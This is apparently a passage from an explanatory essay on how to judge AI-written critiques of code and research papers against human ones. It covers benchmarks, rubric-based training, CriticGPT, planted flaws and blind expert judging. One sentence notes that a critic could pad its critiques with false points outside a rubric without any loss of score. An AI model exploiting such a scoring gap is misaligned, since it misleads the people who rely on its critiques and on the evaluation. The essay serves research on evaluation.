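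When judges rank comments, a machine's can place above the human ones, which is impossible if the human comments are the answer key. But the judges may have preferred the machine's polished prose, even though they were told to ignore style. Heumüller and Ortmeier suggest having a model polish the human comments too and checking that judges can't tell the two apart. The researchers also kept only cases where every comment was at most 1,000 characters long, which excluded people's longer and perhaps more careful reviews.

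### Counting the comments developers act on

CodeReviewBench uses the developer's behavior as the answer key instead of an expert's opinion. A tool's suggestion counts as useful if the developer changes the code in the way it suggested, and as a false alarm if the developer ignores it. GPT-5 Nano lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer later fixed, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion. The benchmark has scored more than 500,000 pull requests and adds new ones daily, so it is much harder to memorize than a fixed key.

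The matching seems fairly reliable. Experts who repeated 125 of the decisions gave a definite answer on 111 and agreed with the model on 85.6% of those. Other experts' judgments of 150 comments also supported the idea that developers' actions are some indication of a comment's quality. Tools whose comments the experts more often found accurate tended to have higher precision (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

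Developers' actions are an imperfect answer key, though. Developers may ignore a good suggestion because they are busy, or fix the problem in a later pull request that the benchmark doesn't connect to the first. The researchers excluded more than half of the pull requests because nobody visibly acted after the tool's review. They also warn that developers might favor suggestions that are easy to carry out over those that matter most.

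Recall is also distorted because a tool's suggestions influence which fixes end up on the list. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sees the machine's five points, fixes three of the real flaws they identify and changes nothing else. The machine gets a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, although it missed two of the six flaws. Flaws that neither the tool nor the developer noticed are not counted.

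The choice of key can change the ranking completely. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues compared how the tools ranked on this benchmark and on the experts' key for the 50 pull requests. The correlation was 0.69 for precision, 0.53 for recall (not statistically significant) and −0.05 for F1. Experts and developers roughly agree on which tools make worthwhile comments, but the F1 rankings under the two keys are almost uncorrelated. With only 11 tools, even the correlation for precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94.

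Most of the researchers who built the benchmark work at Martian, which maintains it. Two work at Greptile and Augment. Both companies sell tools that the benchmark ranks, and their earlier data went into the experts' answer key. The researchers say they audited this data independently, and they have published their code.

The benchmark doesn't score human reviewers, so it provides no human standard. A researcher could use the same method to count how often developers act on colleagues' comments, but developers may do what a colleague asks because that colleague has to approve the change.

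### Whether unlike means worse

A machine critic that scores low against a human key differs from human critics but isn't necessarily worse. Yang, Thelwall and He examined these differences in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (September 2026). They collected 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and had the open model Gemma3-27B review each paper once. They split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions, which Gemma then classified.

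For 600 of the papers, Gemma also wrote a review using an expert prompt, which emphasized concerns of experienced reviewers, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. The table shows the averages for these 600 papers.

| Measure | Human | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about ideas, contribution or significance (%) | 44.6 | 37.7 | 40.6 |
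| Depth of argument behind each weakness (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses both high-level and well argued (%) | 8.8 | 11.6 | 37.7 |
| Questions that point to a specific improvement (%) | 43.7 | 36.4 | 30.7 |

People more often questioned a paper's ideas and suggested improvements, while Gemma more often spelled out its reasoning. The expert prompt brought Gemma slightly closer to people on the first measure and moved it further away on the other three.

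These are percentages of each review's points, and Gemma made many more points. Across the full set of papers, a human review listed 6.9 weaknesses on average and a Gemma review 13.5. The shares of high-level weaknesses in that set were 45.1% and 37.9%, which gives about

6.9 × 0.451 = 3.1

high-level weaknesses in a human review and

13.5 × 0.379 = 5.1

in one by Gemma. An author reading a single review would therefore get more of this kind of criticism from Gemma, even though it makes up a smaller share. Each paper had about four human reviewers, however, and together they raised about 12, including any repeats.

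None of this shows which reviews were better. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the weaknesses were real or whether the comments helped anyone improve a paper, and they say their measures describe reviews without ranking them. A review that lists thirteen weaknesses could be thorough or padded. The classification is also uncertain. Gemma's agreement with human labels on whether a weakness came with reasons had a kappa of only 0.31, while another model, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.73. Most of the differences kept their direction when Qwen3-32B did the classifying or wrote the reviews. Some of the human reviews may also contain machine-written text, since earlier research found signs of it in reviews for the 2024 conference.

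The results show that a model's critiques can look more expert without becoming more similar to those of human experts. The expert prompt more than tripled the share of Gemma's criticisms that were both high-level and well argued, to over four times the human share. A judge that rewards this style would rate Gemma far above the people whose reviews were used as the standard.

Because models critique differently from people, the points they make that match no human critique are worth checking, and evidence from code review suggests that many will be valid. The share depends on how strict the check is. The two readers of the c-CRAB comments accepted 84% as useful, a category that included suggested improvements. For CodeReviewBench, experts judged that 61% of the comments they read identified a real problem.

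### Human critiques as a source of criteria

Human critiques can also teach a model what to look for, even if no single critique is complete. EnGRICH, published in October 2026, applies this idea to models that critique two answers and choose the better one. Training usually rewards such a model only for choosing correctly, so a model that writes bad critiques can still earn the reward half the time by guessing.

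Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000, from HelpSteer3, had human critiques. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each of these critiques into a rubric, a short list of points that a good critique should make. A second model learned from the rubrics to write similar ones for new pairs of answers, without seeing any human critique. A third learned to mark each rubric point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. The score is

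Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Getting a point wrong costs more than leaving it out.

If the rubric in the earlier example consists of the person's three flaws, the machine matches two and misses one, so its Keypoint-F1 is 4/5, or 80%, compared with 50% under ordinary F1. If the machine had made a false claim about the third flaw instead of omitting it, it would have scored 4/6, or 67%. Keypoint-F1 ignores points outside the rubric, so the machine isn't penalized for the two real flaws that the person missed or for its one false point. A critic could therefore add false criticisms outside the rubric without lowering its score. The trained model's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so padding probably doesn't explain its results.

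In training, a wrong choice earned 0 and a right choice earned 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1. When the model chose the wrong answer in all eight attempts at a comparison, it could revise one of them after seeing the marked rubric. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks that test how well a model chooses between answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
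| Reward for the right choice | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Also rewarded for resembling human critiques | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The third row shows the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which uses human critiques as an answer key. It did no better overall than rewarding the choice alone. Using the critiques as a source of criteria added about 3 points.

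The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Performance rose with the number of critiques, so the critiques seem to contain information that the labels don't. But Qwen3.7-Max wrote a rubric for each human critique, so more critiques also meant more help from a strong model. Having Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics without the human critiques would show how much the critiques contributed.

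Even a critic trained this way mostly makes different points than people do. The Gemma version scored 19.4% on the one-to-one matching described earlier, up from 15.0% without the Keypoint-F1 bonus. Both figures cover only comparisons where every model tested had chosen the right answer, so wrong choices can't explain the low agreement.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether the critiques improved answers. For each of 1,164 mathematics, programming and general questions, a fixed model wrote eight answers. The critic picked two and criticized them, and the fixed model used the critique to combine them into a final answer. Compared with answers the fixed model wrote directly, the final answers improved more with EnGRICH's critic than with critics from the other training methods. This was true for both fixed models tested.

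That supports the method as a whole, but not necessarily the critiques. A critic that is better at picking two good answers out of eight would raise the final score even if its comments were useless. An experiment could isolate what the comments contribute by giving every critic the same two answers and adding a condition where the fixed model combines them without a critique.

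## When machine critiques match or beat human ones

A human score makes sense as a ceiling only if people write better critiques than machines. In 2022 they clearly did. By 2024 a trained critic model was beating paid programmers at finding bugs in short programs, and in 2026 whether people or machines write better critiques depends on the field and the kind of flaw.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that their best critic model wrote helpful critiques of summaries much less often than people did, but it could still help people find flaws. The researchers had some labelers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, then gave these to other labelers to criticize. The half who worked alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and the half who also saw eight model critiques found it 45% of the time.

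The people who had hidden the flaws also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques from people working alone and 71% of those from people with the model's help, so the labelers weren't simply passing on bad suggestions. The researchers had picked long passages to make the effect of the help easier to see. Even so, the human score was a modest standard. It was higher than the machine's, but people missed nearly three quarters of the hidden flaws.

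Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI used these rankings to reward CriticGPT during reinforcement learning.

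Contractors from the same pool wrote the human critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors rated four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them.

On programs with inserted bugs, the raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught many more bugs than people did. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. Both tests put the model at a disadvantage, because the contractors had chosen inserted bugs that a critic could miss, and a person had already noticed each of the ChatGPT mistakes.

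McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They note that the contractors don't represent the best that people can do. Longer reviews make more claims, so they are more likely to find the bug but also raise more false alarms. The models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

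Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted, edited or added comments. These human-model teams wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. But raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones, so the person mostly helped by removing false alarms.

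The lead didn't extend to hard problems. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running either. Model critiques made no significant difference, because the critic usually couldn't find the bug.

### Code review in 2026

The most recent studies of code review seem to contradict one another. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 human comments recommending code changes and had ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, review the same files. The model made the same recommendation in only 10% of cases, or 23% counting partial matches.

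However, it also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing a person had written. The researchers inspected 292 of these and found 115 meaningful. If that share holds for the rest, the model made about

1,189 × 115 / 292 = 468

meaningful comments that the human reviewers had not made, slightly more than the 447 human comments. One pointed out that a program shortened the wrong variable, a real bug that the human review had missed. The researchers weren't developers on these projects and knew which comments came from the model, so the 468 is a rough figure. It still suggests that an old model with a score of 10% against human comments could raise as many useful points as people did, along with plenty of useless ones.

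A better test is whether a critic finds bugs that someone later confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of its 1,000 bugs before the project accepted the change. The other half got past review and were reported and fixed later. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first kind and 64.2% of the second within its five most important comments. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

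These figures don't directly show whether the agent beats people, because the human reviewers caught all of the first kind and none of the second by definition. But they do show when it would. Suppose that for every 100 bugs that reviewers catch, e bugs escape. The agent finds more bugs than the reviewers if

79.6 + 0.642e > 100

which means that e has to be more than about 32. The agent is therefore ahead wherever human reviewers catch fewer than 100 / 132 = 76% of the bugs.

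This calculation leaves out false alarms, which the benchmark doesn't count. It also assumes that the bugs in the benchmark are typical, although the benchmark could include an escaped bug only if somebody eventually noticed it. On a company's private code, scores dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Scores are lower on other benchmarks too, and in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) the strongest agent detected only about a third of the known defects.

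### Where people still see more

People look strongest at reviewing instruction files, a new kind of document that many software projects now include to tell coding agents what rules to follow. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files and had three agents review the same changes. Each agent recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they recovered 6.9%.

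Human and AI reviewers also noticed different things in practice. In the projects' own reviews, missing content accounted for 24.6% of human concerns and 5.4% of AI concerns, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of human concerns and 19.0% of AI concerns. People also asked whether a rule should exist, which requires knowing what the project is for. The three agents matched one of the 146 human complaints that a rule was trivial or useless.

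Yang, He and Zhou conclude that the agents are "structurally blind" to such concerns, but the evidence is limited. The study had no second group of human reviewers, so a reader can't tell how many of these concerns another person would have raised. The agents' reviews may also have been cursory, since 32% of those by Codex were under 600 characters.

At least one of the human judgments is also doubtful. Two agents told an author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, which the researchers describe as an invention, but Java 25 has had long-term support since September 2025. The agents had probably judged an older file by what was true when they ran. That is still a mistake, but the remedy is to tell the agent the file's date.

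### Scientific papers and physics

Kim and colleagues found that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of scientific papers were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2%, against 92.3%), but it made up for this by raising more important issues. Its errors included asking particle physicists to publish details that their field normally keeps within the collaboration.

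The percentages don't show how many criticisms each side made. GPT-5.2 could make at most five per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Across all the papers, experts gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2. A reviser that can act on a long list might therefore improve a paper more with the human review, though an author who has time for only a few points would do better with GPT-5.2's.

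A much larger trial had a similar outcome. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasizing minor issues and making technical errors of their own.

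The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. The AI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so authors had less reason to resent them. This could help explain why authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than the conference's reviewers did.

In theoretical physics, an apparent model error may be an error in the expert's own answer. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but when the researchers asked the specialists to look again, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right.

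An expert who wrote critiques from the original solutions would have told the model to change correct answers. Gold feedback on problems like these could therefore lower the score, and a machine critic that approved the answers would seem to have missed mistakes. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal cases where the model and the specialist made the same error, but these were probably rare because the answers were hard to guess.

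*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts disagreements over a model's answer by cause. The model may be wrong, the grader may have failed to recognize a correct answer, or the question or reference solution may be faulty. An experimenter can sort disagreements between human and machine critics the same way before deciding which critic was right.

### Explaining a machine score above the human one

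None of the comparisons above gave human and machine critiques to the same reviser. A critique that experts prefer won't necessarily lead to a better repair. When a repair study does find that machine critiques lead to better repairs, the machine may be the better critic, but there are several other explanations to rule out first.

The human critics may have been tired or rushed. AAAI needed more than 28,000 people to handle its submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before, and their reviews probably don't show what a careful expert can do. Giving a random subset of the answers to fresh critics with twice as much time would test for this. Randomizing the order of the answers would also let researchers compare each person's first and last critiques of a session.

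Machine critiques may match or beat human ones because their wording suits the model making the repairs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers more often name a flaw and propose a fix in the same comment. People's comments are easier to read, but 31% of those on human-written code are about understanding the change. A model might simply answer a question such as "Why does this need a lock?", which could have prompted a colleague to find a bug. Researchers can test this explanation by having an editor put both sets of critiques into the same format, without adding or removing information, and then rerunning the repairs. Repeating the test with a model from another developer would show whether the advantage is specific to one model.

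The machine critique may also have leaked the answer. Masking answers in both sets of critiques removes the obvious leaks, but the critic may also have memorized the solution during training. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web access, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that such models have memorized large parts of the literature. An experimenter can check for this by using problems written after the critic's training ended, or private problems, as CRBugBench does.

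Suppose machine critiques lead to 70% correct answers and human ones to 60% (all figures here are invented). The experimenter then makes three changes, one after another.

| Conditions | Machine (%) | Human (%) | Machine's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Answers masked | 67 | 59 | 8 |
| Also in the same format | 67 | 63 | 4 |
| Also with fresh critics and more time | 67 | 65 | 2 |

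Leakage accounts for 2 points of the original lead, wording for 4, and the critics' working conditions for 2. Making the changes in another order could divide the points differently, because the effects may overlap. The last 2 points could be due to better diagnosis or to chance. To test whether the machine diagnoses better, experts who don't know the source of each critique should count the real flaws it identifies.

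### Planted flaws

When human critiques are no longer good enough to set the ceiling, an experimenter can plant flaws in correct answers and count how many each critic finds. A perfect score is finding every planted flaw, and both people and machines can fall short of it. Writing subtle flaws by hand is slow, and collecting the data for CriticGPT took several months. Models can write them much faster. Biswas and colleagues, for example, tested their system on published papers with artificial errors.

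The main weakness of planted flaws is that they differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' contractors inserted were more severe than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to find. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted out of its critiques. Someone should also check that each planted flaw makes the answer wrong, as people did for a sample of the flaws Don-Yehiya and colleagues used.

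Scoring critics only on the planted flaws they find also rewards them for listing everything they can think of. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that code review agents designed to find every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings. It helps to limit the number of comments and to include some answers without a planted flaw, to measure how often each critic raises a false alarm.

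### Flaws confirmed by tests, proofs or later fixes

Natural flaws are more realistic, but something other than a critic's opinion has to confirm them, such as a failing test, a proof checker, or a bug report followed by a fix. Software projects have long records of such flaws, but extracting them takes work. For the bugs that had escaped review, the CRBugBench team started with 195,075 accepted changes that looked like fixes and had 689 usable cases after sampling and filtering. The team checked 40 bugs from the whole collection and found that 37 were real and detectable from what the reviewer could see.

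A list of confirmed flaws is a good way to measure what a critic misses, but because the list is incomplete, it is little help in judging the critic's other comments. It also overrepresents flaws that a test or a user can expose. No test can determine whether an instruction file contains a pointless rule or a summary stresses the wrong event, and human judgment seems most useful for flaws like these.

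### Pooled critiques judged blind

For such flaws, an experimenter can collect critiques from several people and machines, have experts judge every point without knowing who made it, and use all the valid points as the list of flaws. This gives people and machines the same chance to add to the list. The judging is slow, and experts in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours per set.

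The pool will still be incomplete. If all flaws were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, the overlap between two human reviewers in that study (25.8%) would also be the share of flaws that each one finds. Three reviewers together would then find

1 − (1 − 0.258)³ = 59%

The true share is probably lower, because some flaws are more obvious than others and reviewers tend to agree on those. Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human ones, because the criticisms of two AI reviewers matched about six times as often as those of two people. In the Code Review Agent Benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that four tools together passed only about 40% of the tests, while the best single tool passed 32%.

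Removing names also isn't enough to hide the source. Kim's AI reviewers presented each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, a format that human reviewers didn't use, so the experts could easily have recognized them. Rewriting all the points in one style would make the judging closer to blind. Experts will still disagree about which flaws matter. When two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time.

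### People working with a model

The remaining option is an assisted ceiling, set by critiques from people who can use a model. These critiques cost at least as much as ordinary human ones, and CriticGPT's results suggest that their main benefit is fewer false alarms.

But people don't always benefit from AI help. Crupi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some starting from an AI review. Those who did tended to look only at the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without a model fixed more bugs correctly and submitted fewer wrong fixes than those with one. Participants in Olausson and colleagues' study saw GPT-4's critiques before writing their own, so they may have had the same problem.

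When humans write critiques with a model's help, the ceiling they set changes whenever the model does, which makes it hard to compare studies from different years. If the same model is also the machine critic, the assisted humans and the critic will tend to miss the same flaws, and the gap between them will look smaller than it is.

Most of these problems are easier to manage if people write their own critique first, then see the model's and revise. The experimenter saves both versions and gets an unaided and an assisted ceiling from the same critics. Some of the improvement would come from taking a second look, so a control group should have the same extra time without seeing the model's critique.
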